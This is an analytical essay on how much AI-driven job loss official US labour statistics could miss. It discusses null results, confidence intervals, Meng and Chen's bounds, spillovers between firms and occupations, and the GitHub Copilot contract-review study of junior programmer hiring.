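Economists who doubt that AI has cost many jobs often cite official data in which workers in exposed occupations, all ages combined, have done about as well as other workers. Each of these findings is a null result, an estimate that researchers can't tell apart from zero. The true effect may still be some way above or below zero. With a bathroom scale accurate to within two kilograms, you can't tell whether someone has lost one kilogram, but you can tell that they haven't lost twenty. So it matters how large a job loss could go undetected in the official data.

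### What the trackers report

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share in occupations exposed to AI should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had barely moved in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. People from exposed jobs were not becoming a larger share of the unemployed either. The mix was changing slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

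The researchers concede that their method would detect a burning house but might miss "a small fire starting on the stove". The Stanford shortfall of about 40,000 young workers is small, at 0.9% of a sample of 4.6 million, and older workers' employment in the same occupations grew. A tracker of whole occupations could easily show no effect even if the Stanford estimate is right.

In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, a report for EIG, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) sorted workers in the official household survey into fifths by exposure to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and 0.94 among the least exposed. They then looked for displaced workers who might not appear as unemployed. People in the most exposed occupations were the least likely to leave the labour force, and they weren't changing occupations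 more often than before the pandemic or moving to less exposed ones.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag also considered how AI could remove jobs without harming exposed workers. Suppose a firm employs one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones, and AI starts doing a third of the skilled worker's tasks. The firm lays off one of the less skilled workers and gives his work to the skilled one. A comparison by occupation would then show a job loss among less exposed workers, making exposed workers look better off. Eckhardt and Goldschlag therefore checked total employment by industry, and found that industries with the most exposed workers had grown steadily since the pandemic.

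Eckhardt and Goldschlag got broadly similar results with five different scores for exposure to AI. With two of the scores, including the main one in the Stanford study, unemployment rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. Eckhardt and Goldschlag consider these differences very small, and add that even a large one wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

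SIEPR later ran their code on data into 2026, which gives the comparison sceptics now quote most.

| Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2025 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 2022 to 2026 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Over the whole period, unemployment rose slightly less among the most exposed. But the two rows together imply that in the year or so after early 2025, unemployment rose by nearly half a percentage point among the most exposed and fell slightly among the least exposed. This is weak evidence that the most exposed began to fare worse, because the start dates may not match exactly and neither publication gives a margin of error for the change. Still, it is a reason not to treat the 2026 figures as simply confirming the 2025 ones.

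Similar percentage-point rises in unemployment among exposed and less exposed workers may not mean that AI had no effect either, because exposed workers normally have less unemployment. In an invented example, the rate for exposed workers rises from 2% to 2.77%, an increase of almost two-fifths, while the rate for less exposed workers rises from 5% to 5.85%, an increase of about a sixth. Researchers who assume that both rates would have risen by the same number of points without AI will find no effect, while those who assume the same proportional increase will find one.

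Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic based their score of exposure to AI on how people use Claude. A task counts if AI could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude assists. Computer programmers score highest, at 75% of their tasks, while cooks and lifeguards score zero. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who score zero. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has changed only slightly since ChatGPT's release, by an amount indistinguishable from zero.

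The researchers also report how large an effect they could have detected, which most researchers don't do. A change of about one percentage point in the unemployment gap would be detectable, as would a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%. If the most exposed tenth of American workers all lost their jobs, the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%, which would be obvious without a statistical test.

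Fairlie and Wu (2026) also reported a null result in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They looked at June, July and August 2026, reasoning that this might be the first year with enough AI use at work to show an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

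### How precise the estimates are

Researchers usually express what a null result leaves open with a 95% confidence interval. If its assumptions hold, the method used to calculate the interval captures the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. At that standard, the data rule out effects outside the interval and are compatible with those inside it.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true effect of about

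$$1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$$

standard errors. The 1.96 is the distance from zero that an estimate must reach to count as significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin that keeps four estimates in five beyond that line despite random error. A study with low power will usually report no significant effect whether or not there is one, so its null result carries little information.

For AI, it is useful to compare a study's precision with the size of effect that AI could plausibly have had so far. Meng and Chen attempt this in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026). They start from workers' own reports that generative AI saves between 1.4% and 2.2% of all working hours. If employers turned every saved hour into lost jobs, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, between 2.2 million and 3.5 million of about 159 million American jobs would disappear. Even if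 all 3.5 million people stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise from 4% to only about 6%.

Full conversion of saved time into job losses is an extreme case, because workers and firms use much of that time to do more. It is still a useful benchmark, since a study that can't rule out a loss that large can't rule out smaller ones either.

### The bounds of 0.39 and 0.45

To compare the benchmark with employment data, Meng and Chen need a common unit. They assume that employment in an occupation responds to the share of its work time that people do with AI:

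$$\Delta \log L = -q \times h$$

Here $L$ is employment, $h$ is the share of work time done with AI, and $q$ is the response they want to bound. For small changes, $q$ is roughly the percentage of jobs lost for each 1% of work time spent using AI. If $q$ is 0.4 and workers in an occupation use AI for 10% of their time, the occupation loses about 4% of its jobs.

The benchmark value of $q$ comes from the same worker surveys. Dividing the hours saved by the hours spent using AI gives about 0.36, so an hour with AI saves about 22 minutes. Under full conversion, each 1% of work time done with AI would therefore remove 0.36% of jobs.

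Meng and Chen then used the household survey to rebuild two existing comparisons of more and less exposed occupations. One follows the Budget Lab's design, and the other follows an earlier tracker by Bharat Chandar, one of the Stanford authors.

| Comparison | Growth of exposed jobs relative to others | 95% interval | Largest $q$ the data allow | $q$ under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | −5.0% to +7.6% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
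| Chandar's design, late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% | 0.45 | 0.35 |

In both rows, the data allow a larger response than full conversion would produce. The household survey therefore can't rule out that employers turned every hour saved by AI into lost jobs. In the Budget Lab comparison, full conversion would have made exposed jobs grow about 4.6% less than others, and the interval extends to 5.0%. A rough conversion of the published interval also gives a bound of 0.39, although Meng and Chen couldn't reconstruct all of the Budget Lab's weights.

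The interval in the table's first row implies a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If employers had turned all of the saved hours into lost jobs, a study this precise would have found a significant decline only about 30% of the time. If they had turned half of the hours into lost jobs, the figure would be about 11%. For an 80% chance of finding a significant decline, the true relative decline would have to be about 9%.

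The estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers is also too imprecise to rule out full conversion. Meng and Chen compared job growth in 686 occupations from May 2022 to May 2025 and found slightly lower growth in occupations more exposed to AI, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% for the interval to exclude full conversion. That would take roughly four to eight times as much independent data, and there aren't thousands more occupations to add.

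### How far to trust the bounds

The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is thin. Meng and Chen estimated their intervals by redrawing groups of occupations at random and recalculating the result each time. In one variant, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, 499 redraws gave a bound that excluded full conversion. Nearly two million redraws gave a bound of 0.38, which did not exclude it, so the result for this variant is too close to call.

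The calculation also assumes that people's use of AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure score. A comparison of 22 broad occupational groups suggests that it rises at only about 23% of the assumed rate. If that held for individual occupations, the exposed and less exposed groups would differ far less in real AI use than Meng and Chen assume, and the same employment figures would allow a $q$ of about 1.7, nearly five times the full-conversion benchmark. But the 23% estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −9% to 56%, and averages for broad groups may hide the pattern within them.

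The method relies on other assumptions that, if false, could bias the result in either direction. Employment must respond to AI equally in every occupation, exposed occupations must not have been growing or shrinking for other reasons, and AI must not affect less exposed workers. The last assumption excludes cases where a skilled worker with AI takes over a colleague's job.

Meng and Chen state that they made several choices after seeing the results, including which occupations to keep and how to match occupation codes over time. Researchers who do this can bias their results without intending to. The bounds are best read as an indication of scale. They support the claim that the household survey is too imprecise to detect the job losses that AI could plausibly have caused by early 2026, but they do not show that any such losses occurred.

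### Why unemployment can miss a slow decline

Unemployment figures are a particularly poor way to detect a gradual loss of jobs, because people don't stay unemployed for as long as the jobs stay lost. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of lost jobs put somebody into unemployment, and that 45% of the unemployed leave unemployment each month, either for work or because they stop looking. If AI removed 1,000 jobs a month, 250 people a month would become unemployed, and their number would settle at

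$$\frac{250}{0.45} \approx 556$$

After three years, 36,000 jobs would have gone and only about 560 people would be unemployed because of it at any one time.

Meng and Chen re-estimated the Anthropic comparison and found that the unemployment gap had widened by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.58. On the assumptions above, a rise of 0.58 points would mean the group was losing about 1% of its jobs every month. The unemployment figures alone can't rule that out, but the employment figures can, because the number of exposed jobs would then have fallen behind by far more than 5%. A sudden wave of layoffs would be much easier to see in unemployment, because many people would lose their jobs before the first of them found new ones.

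Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, raise the related possibility that AI is slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. The Anthropic study contains some evidence for this. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but the rate at which 22–25-year-olds started jobs in those occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. The drop was barely statistically significant, and there was no drop among older workers. Many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation for the survey to record, so a comparison of unemployment by occupation leaves them out.

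### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can accept that the data are imprecise and still point out that they rule out large job losses. The interval in the Budget Lab comparison excludes a relative fall of more than 5% in exposed jobs. If AI had already removed a tenth of those jobs, let alone the half of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei warned about, the household survey would very probably have shown it. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, agrees that the overall effect on employment is probably small, even though his payroll study is the leading evidence of harm to young workers.

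The interval runs from a relative loss of 5.0% to a relative gain of 7.6%, with a central estimate of a 1.3% gain, so it leaves room for hidden job creation as well as hidden job losses. Values near the middle of the interval also fit the data better than those at its edges, and full conversion is close to the edge, about 1.8 standard errors from the estimate. A claim that AI has reduced employment therefore needs positive evidence, because the interval also includes no effect and job gains.

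The same demand applies to people who look for the effect in smaller groups. In Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that some group of workers will always be doing badly, so researchers should have a reason in advance to think that a particular group is the canary "instead of a pigeon or a sparrow". He also finds it odd that the Stanford study shows no slowdown in pay, because a large fall in demand for workers should normally lower pay as well as headcount. Young workers are a better choice than Smith allows, since people were predicting trouble for entry-level jobs before the Stanford results came out. His point about pay is harder to answer, though Brynjolfsson's explanation, that employers find it easier not to hire than to cut pay, would account for some of it.

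Estimates from Danish registers ruled out average effects on pay and hours larger than 2%, a much tighter null result than the American ones. The American estimates should also become more informative if people use AI more. Generative AI's share of working hours rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in mid-2026. If that share doubled, an hour with AI still saved about as much time as it does now, and the Budget Lab comparison still gave the same interval, the largest $q$ compatible with that interval would fall from 0.39 to about 0.2, well below full conversion.

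## From single firms and occupations to the whole labour market

Even with more precise data on exposed occupations, or a complete and honest list of AI layoffs, economists could not work out how many jobs AI has removed overall. Both sources cover only part of the labour market, and a job lost there may be replaced by one elsewhere or lead to further losses. The think tank FAI raises this objection to layoff announcements, but it applies equally to executives' answers and payroll studies.

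### Cuts and hires in the same firm

Suppose a bank dismisses 300 call-centre workers because of AI, leaves 100 trainee posts empty and hires 150 people to run and check the new system. It announces 300 job cuts, but the net effect on its employment is

$$-300 - 100 + 150 = -250$$

If the firm had hired 450 people for the system, AI would have added 50 jobs, but the announced figure would still have been 300. The CFO survey avoids this problem because it covers total employment.

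Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured both sides for the years 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They used online résumés to identify the AI applications each firm had built, then matched those applications to the tasks of the firm's other workers. An occupation whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5% of its share of the firm's workforce over five years. The loss was smaller where AI covered only a few of the occupation's tasks, because workers could spend the time they saved on their other tasks.

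After allowing for both effects, employment in well-paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid, least exposed ones in the same firm. But firms that adopted AI grew faster and already employed more people in exposed occupations, so the well-paid exposed jobs' share of employment across the economy rose slightly. Food preparation workers' share of employment fell, although AI hardly affected their tasks, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly. These results are all shares, which always add up to 100%, so they can't show whether the total number of jobs rose or fell.

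Firms can also change the tasks in a job without adding or removing positions. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored 9.4 million American job adverts by how far AI could speed up the tasks they listed. The average score fell during 2023 and later partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, about 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer of the exposed kinds of job, and about 39% from firms changing the tasks in jobs they continued to advertise. Layoff counts capture neither change, and payroll records don't capture the second because the job title stays the same.

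### Jobs won from rivals

Imagine two insurance offices with 100 workers each that compete for the same clients. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers. Its rival loses clients and shrinks to 85. A study that compares adopters with other firms would calculate

$$(110 - 100) - (85 - 100) = 25$$

and find that AI adds 25 jobs at each adopter, although the two offices together have lost five.

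Growth at firms that adopt AI is therefore weak evidence that AI creates jobs overall. Hampole and colleagues addressed a different concern, that successful firms are more likely to adopt AI. They used the fact that some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made adoption cheaper. This is good evidence that AI made the adopters grow, but some of that growth may have come from taking business from rivals.

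Surveys of executives can also miss jobs lost to competitors that use AI. The CFO survey asks how a firm's own use of AI has affected its employment, so the finance chief at the shrinking office could truthfully answer that it had no effect. The adopter would report a gain of ten jobs, and the survey would show growth in an industry that had shrunk.

In the survey, large firms expected AI to reduce their headcount in 2026, while small firms expected a slight gain. Baslandze and colleagues found that this difference came entirely from firms that invest in AI. Small firms might use AI to serve customers whom nobody served before, which would add jobs, or to take work from larger competitors, which might not. The survey can't distinguish between these uses. Layoff announcements are an even worse guide to total employment, because they come mostly from large companies, the group that expects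 cuts.

Other effects reach firms that don't compete with the adopter. Clients who pay less for insurance may spend the savings in restaurants, which then hire more waiters, while the rival's former staff eat out less. In either case, a restaurant owner wouldn't think to mention AI in a survey.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues studied American job adverts from 2010 to 2018 and found that workplaces that adopted AI cut their hiring for non-AI positions. Any effect on total employment in exposed occupations, however, was too small to detect. Other employers may have made up the difference, or too few workplaces may have adopted AI to affect the total. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms that replaced labour with AI, notes that total demand for workers could still rise if firms' need for people to install and maintain AI grew faster than AI replaced other workers.

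### Employers and occupations that don't exist yet

A survey of existing firms cannot capture hiring by firms founded later. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of 502,000 lost jobs comes only from existing firms, and that the net loss could be smaller if new firms hire some of the workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses, so their Stanford payroll study may have the same gap even when firms can enter and leave the sample.

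This omission can be enormous over a few decades. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses Census Bureau records to follow American employers as computers spread. Combined employment at firms operating before 1978 fell by 5.7 million over the next twenty years, while the country gained about 37 million jobs. By 1998, firms that first hired in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs.

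These figures don't show that computers created the jobs. New firms would supply much of the net growth in any case, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, while closures count against older firms. A comparison across industries is more relevant. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation had lost about five percentage points more employment at older firms, measured against their 1978 total, and new firms had offset less than one point of that loss. By 1998 the extra loss at older firms was about nine points and the extra gain at new firms about six, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

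If AI follows the same sequence, official statistics will record its job losses years before its job gains. In job flows up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no link between AI exposure and employment at either new or existing firms. In their model, AI spreads over seven years, and total paid hours fall by about a quarter of a percent before recovering after about seven years. If jobs fell by the same proportion, roughly 400,000 would be lost, close to what the finance chiefs expected for 2026. The dip appears only because the model assumes that firms need time to expand after their costs fall. Esposito and Zhang concede that the data so far would look the same if AI had no effect.

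They also cite studies that found business formation rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting a company. This evidence comes from applications and registrations, and a founder who uses AI to write code and answer customers may never hire anyone. Both authors work at micro1, an AI company.

New occupations cause a similar difficulty. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Exposure scores start from an official list of existing occupations, so a worker in a new kind of job gets the closest existing code, or none. In their 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that most studies examined how jobs are lost or transformed and few examined how they are created, which makes the net effect hard to assess.

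### A gap with no jobs lost

Difference-in-differences has a limit of its own, which remains even when the data cover every worker. Take two occupations with 100 workers each, one exposed to AI and one not. Because of AI, five people leave the exposed occupation and find work in the other. The comparison gives

$$(95 - 100) - (105 - 100) = -10$$

The ratio is now 95 to 105, a gap of about 10%, but total employment is still 200. The gap is ten jobs although only five people moved, because each move makes one group smaller and the other larger. Someone who read the 10% as a loss would count ten lost jobs when there were none.

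The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the exposed workers are accountants and the others are office cleaners. AI lets firms manage with 95 accountants, and the smaller offices then need only 95 cleaners. The comparison gives

$$(95 - 100) - (95 - 100) = 0$$

although AI has removed ten jobs. Parallel trends holds in both stories, since neither occupation would have changed without AI, so a long shared history before AI would not expose the problem. The failure lies in a separate assumption, that AI leaves the comparison group alone.

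The Stanford figures show how much depends on this assumption. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the sample went from 194,000 to 173,000 in the more exposed occupations and from 146,000 to 161,000 in the others. Suppose AI caused the entire 19% gap, and that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The total effect could still be any of these:

| What AI did to less exposed occupations | Young workers employed without AI | Effect of AI on the total |
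|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 375,000 | −41,000 |
| Sent them the workers whom exposed occupations lost | 334,000 | 0 |
| Reduced their employment by 5% | 395,000 | −61,000 |

In the middle row, AI diverted about 18,000 young people into less exposed work and left the total unchanged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in the rate at which workers switched between more and less exposed occupations, so a large movement of people already in work is unlikely. Their check doesn't cover a graduate who would have become a programmer but took a first job in a hospital instead.

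Comparing people within one occupation can also miss changes that affect everyone in it. The Danish study found that accountants and other workers who used chatbots fared no differently from colleagues who didn't, but it would have found the same if AI had reduced demand for all accountants equally. The economists Makridis and Johnston made much the same objection in the online magazine ProMarket in 2026.

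### Adding up to a national figure

To get from a relative effect to a total, economists have to assume how customers, firms and workers respond. The simplest model concerns customers. Suppose labour is a firm's only cost and it passes every saving on in lower prices. If output per worker is multiplied by $A$, employment is multiplied by

$$A^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly sales respond to price. In the randomised trials, software developers with AI completed about 26% more tasks, so $A$ is 1.26. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, because customers buy only a little more software when it gets cheaper, employment falls by 11%. If it is 1, employment stays the same, and if it is 2, employment rises by 26%. The trials provide the 1.26 but no information about $\varepsilon$. Firms may also keep part of the saving as profit, in which case prices fall less and sales grow less.

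Even a correct figure for developers would not be a national total, because customers who spend more on software may spend less on other things. Models of the whole economy include these links. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) describe how automating one task can raise productivity and so increase demand for workers in occupations that the technology doesn't touch. The size of that increase depends on how easily workers can change tasks and employers, and researchers who use such models often have to make assumptions about this.

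Economists can also compare larger units, such as cities, which contain more of the effects. If a dismissed programmer finds work in a hospital in the same city, a comparison of occupations shows a gap, but the city's total employment hasn't changed.

Makridis and Johnston compared industries in different states, using records that cover more than 95% of American employers and include firms that opened or closed. By 2024, employment was 3.9% higher for each standard deviation of AI exposure. An industry can therefore grow while some of its occupations lose jobs. But this is another relative estimate, and they did not study movement between sectors, so the extra workers may have come from less exposed industries. The gains also began in 2021, when few firms used AI tools, so AI probably does not explain all of them.

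Comparisons of local areas have pointed the other way. In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025) studied American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, from 2000 to 2020. According to Economic Policy's summary of the research, *AI adoption and jobs*, AI lowered the employment rate in the average zone by 0.6 percentage points compared with a hypothetical zone that adopted no AI. This would equal the national loss only if AI use in one zone did not affect zones without it. But firms in those zones compete with firms elsewhere, and residents buy cheaper services from other zones.

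Huang's *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries to estimate AI's national effect from regional data. Between 2010 and 2021, the employment rate fell by about one percentage point more in commuting zones whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. Huang built a model of regions that trade with each other, set its parameters to reproduce this result exactly, and used it to estimate the national effect of one more AI-using firm per thousand. If AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 27%, the national employment rate rises by 0.14 points, because higher incomes increase demand everywhere. If AI saves much less, the effect can be as low as −0.20 points.

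The same regional evidence therefore fits a national gain or a national loss, depending on the assumed cost saving. Huang's 27% is the average from two experiments with generative AI, which barely existed in the years the data cover. The model also assumes that workers can't move between regions and that trade between regions and changing jobs cost nothing. It predicts that one extra AI-using firm per thousand raises national output by between 2.3% and 5.5%, which is hard to believe because the American economy normally takes one or two years to grow that much. The model is more useful for showing that the national effect can have the opposite sign from the regional one than for estimating the size of the national effect.

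## What would count as stronger evidence

Economists who interpret the existing studies differently could still agree in advance on what a better study would have to do. The disputes so far suggest eight standards, most of which address an objection that one side or the other has raised.

1. Measure who uses AI instead of scoring whose work it could do.
2. Record when each firm or worker started using it.
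3. Find a comparison group, and show that the two groups moved together before AI arrived.
4. Count hires as well as departures, because most of the change so far seems to have come through hiring.
5. Use detailed occupations and ages, since a fall in junior hiring can disappear in a total.
6. Cover all kinds of employer, including small and new ones, or say whom the sample leaves out.
7. State the smallest effect the study could have detected.
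8. Choose the main comparison before seeing the results.

Choosing in advance matters because researchers have so many comparisons available. They can vary the exposure score, the age group, the starting month and the weights. If AI had no effect at all and a team ran 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Measuring AI use doesn't solve the problem by itself. According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), across American sectors, the share of firms using AI has a correlation of 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with the use of specialised software. Companies that buy AI tend to buy other software too, so a simple comparison of users with non-users may pick up the effects of years of unrelated modernisation. Researchers need cases where something other than a firm's own prospects determines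 which firms get AI first.

### A purchase date set by an old contract

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found such a thing in software contracts. They study GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it, which went on sale to large companies in January 2023. All 5,414 firms in the sample were already customers of GitHub, a platform where companies store and review their code. The firms have about 8,300 employees each on average, and together they employ 38% of American programmers.

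At a company this size, a programmer can't install a new tool without approval from lawyers, security staff and buyers, who already meet when the GitHub contract comes up for review. The review dates for 2023 were set by December 2022, before Copilot went on sale, and most depended on the month when the firm had first signed up. A firm with a review in February could therefore buy Copilot more easily than a similar firm with a review in November, for reasons that had little to do with its hiring plans.

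Raymond and Dillon compared firms that had reached their review with firms that hadn't yet. After twelve months, the reviewed firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot. Their monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 14%. Neither departures nor technical headcount changed detectably.

The 7.6% is an average over all reviewed firms, including those that would have bought Copilot anyway and those that still hadn't. If the review affected hiring only by prompting some firms to buy, the effect on those firms must be about five times as large. In log points, which suit large percentage changes better,

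$$\frac{-0.079}{0.193} \approx -0.41$$

which is a fall of about 34%. The same calculation on quarterly data gives 29%, but with an interval that runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Copilot reduced technical hiring and poor evidence of by how much.

The evidence is clearer on where the fall occurred. Neither a role's coding content nor its seniority predicted the decline on its own, but junior posts in coding-heavy roles fell sharply. Among the firms that the review prompted to buy, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change detectably. A study that gave every software engineer the same exposure score would have hidden this difference. The people hired into senior engineering posts were also more experienced, with about 1.3 more years since their first degree.

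The study tested the obvious alternative explanations. If contract reviews simply coincided with annual budget cuts, reviews before Copilot existed should also have been followed by less hiring. They were not, although this test could follow firms for only two quarters. If the firms were freezing office hiring in general, they should also have hired fewer accountants, but they did not. Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had approached the biggest customers early in the year, but controlling for firm size and industry hardly changed the estimates.

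Simpler methods can give badly misleading results for the same firms. When Raymond and Dillon compared all eventual Copilot buyers with firms that never bought it, before and after ChatGPT's release, the buyers' technical hiring appeared to fall by 10% and their technical headcount to rise by 7%. Both results came largely from a 2021 hiring boom at the buyers, which had increased their staff and was ending anyway.

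Technical hiring at the 5,414 firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Copilot accounts for about 10% of that fall counting only the average effect of reaching a review, 19% counting the firms that bought because of a review, and 51% if every buyer reacted as those firms did. People who blame AI and people who blame interest rates can both find support in these estimates.

The study still fails some of the standards. It leaves out small firms, takes its employment data mostly from LinkedIn profiles and stops in June 2025, before companies widely used AI systems that complete whole programming tasks. It doesn't show whether the juniors who weren't hired found work elsewhere. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring doesn't obviously serve the company's interests.

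### What a company's AI bills can show

Payment records can also show when a firm adopted AI. In *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) used records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, and matched 21,559 American firms to workforce data from Revelio Labs. They counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. Over the next two years, headcount grew about 10% more at the heaviest spenders than at similar firms that adopted later, and entry-level headcount grew 12% more. Lighter spenders showed no significant change.

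This doesn't show that AI created those jobs. The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and spent about $34 a month on AI per employee, or roughly $900 in total. By the 24th month the estimated gain in headcount had reached 57%, which is a lot to expect from $900 a month. It seems more likely that growing start-ups buy AI and also hire people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the same doubt.

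The comparison with later adopters should remove much of this problem, and for the lighter spenders the two groups did move together before adoption. For the heavy spenders, headcount differed significantly in three of the eleven earlier months tested, while chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one month in twenty. Firms in this sample chose when to start paying for AI, and a firm may well start just after raising money or winning a big customer. Kharazian and colleagues, who work for Ramp and Revelio, acknowledge that adopters are a highly selected group.

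A Federal Reserve note, Liu and Webber's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), used a third measure, job adverts. It found no reduction in adverts in industries or firms that had adopted more AI, but it covered total adverts, not particular occupations. In Raymond and Dillon's firms, technical adverts fell by about 14% after a review, but technical workers are only 12.6% of staff. If their share of adverts is similar, total adverts would fall by less than 2%, which a study of totals could easily miss.

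The table sets the main sources against the standards that concern data and design.

| Source | How it identifies AI | Trends before AI | Hires and departures | Occupation and age | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's count | Employer's stated reason | No comparison group | Announced cuts only | No | Employers that announce cuts |
| CFO survey | Executive's estimate | No comparison group | Net change only | Broad types of role | About 750 firms, weighted |
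| Census Bureau survey | Firm's report | No comparison group | Direction of net change | No | Representative of US firms |
| Budget Lab tracker | Scores by occupation | Mix already changing faster | Neither | Occupation, few young workers | US households |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Scores by occupation | Groups diverged in the pandemic | Both | Both | ADP clients, few small firms |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | Scores by industry | Some gaps date from the pandemic | Both | Age only | Employers in state wage records |
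| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Dated adverts for AI staff | Similar from 2015 to 2022 | Both | Occupation and seniority | LinkedIn profiles |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers' reports, dated | Records back to 2008 | Both | 11 occupations | 22% of Danes invited |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Dated payments | Heavy spenders differ | Headcount only | Role and seniority | Ramp customers |
| Raymond and Dillon | Dated licences | No difference found in hiring | Both | Technical roles, seniority | Large GitHub customers |

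The sources that cover the whole country mostly contain little information about AI use, and those that record AI use cover one company's customers. Raymond and Dillon say that technical headcount would have to fall by about 3.5% for their data to show the decline clearly.

### Joining records that already exist

Linking firms' AI use to records of every worker they employ would fill the gaps most directly. Denmark has done this for 11 occupations. French researchers did something similar for an earlier generation of AI, matching a national technology survey to employer-employee records for 2018 to 2020. As summarised in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), firms that adopted AI had higher employment and sales, but the effect was slightly negative where they used it for administrative processes.

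The US Census Bureau already has the data for such a study. It surveys firms about whether they use AI, and its wage records show whom those firms hire and lose. But nobody has linked the two, as Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. The Bureau's regular business survey samples about 1.2 million firms, and 10% to 15% respond. If 18% of respondents use AI, a linked file could contain between 22,000 and 32,000 AI-using firms from every industry.

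Linking AI purchase records to Census data would fix the measurement and coverage problems, but it would not explain why some firms adopted AI earlier than others. Researchers would still need an outside reason for the timing, such as GitHub's review dates. Raymond and Dillon note that AI vendors often sell upgrades through contracts with fixed review schedules. If AI companies gave the Census Bureau those schedules along with purchase dates, economists could repeat the Copilot study for other products and occupations.

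### Rollouts, lotteries and sudden changes

Large firms often introduce a tool in one office before another, which lets researchers compare the two. The best-known study of this kind followed 5,179 customer support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. Rinehart told the Senate committee that agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour and that fewer of them quit. *When Less Is More* (2026) tracked AI use and sales at a company that lowered its staff target from 200 AI queries to 100 at different times in different branches.

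Researchers could follow each branch's headcount in the same way, but they would have to watch for two problems. Head office may start with branches that are already short of staff, and it may move people between branches, so that a job lost in one office reappears in the comparison group.

Assigning AI at random solves the problem that early adopters may differ from other workers or firms. Researchers have randomised access to AI among staff at Slovakia's central bank, and among 7,137 workers at 66 firms, who spent 31% less time on email with it. These trials assign AI to individuals, so they can measure time and quality but not the effect on total staffing. If a firm cancels next year's recruitment because half its workers have become faster, the workers with and without AI will both have fewer new colleagues, and comparing the two groups won't show the effect.

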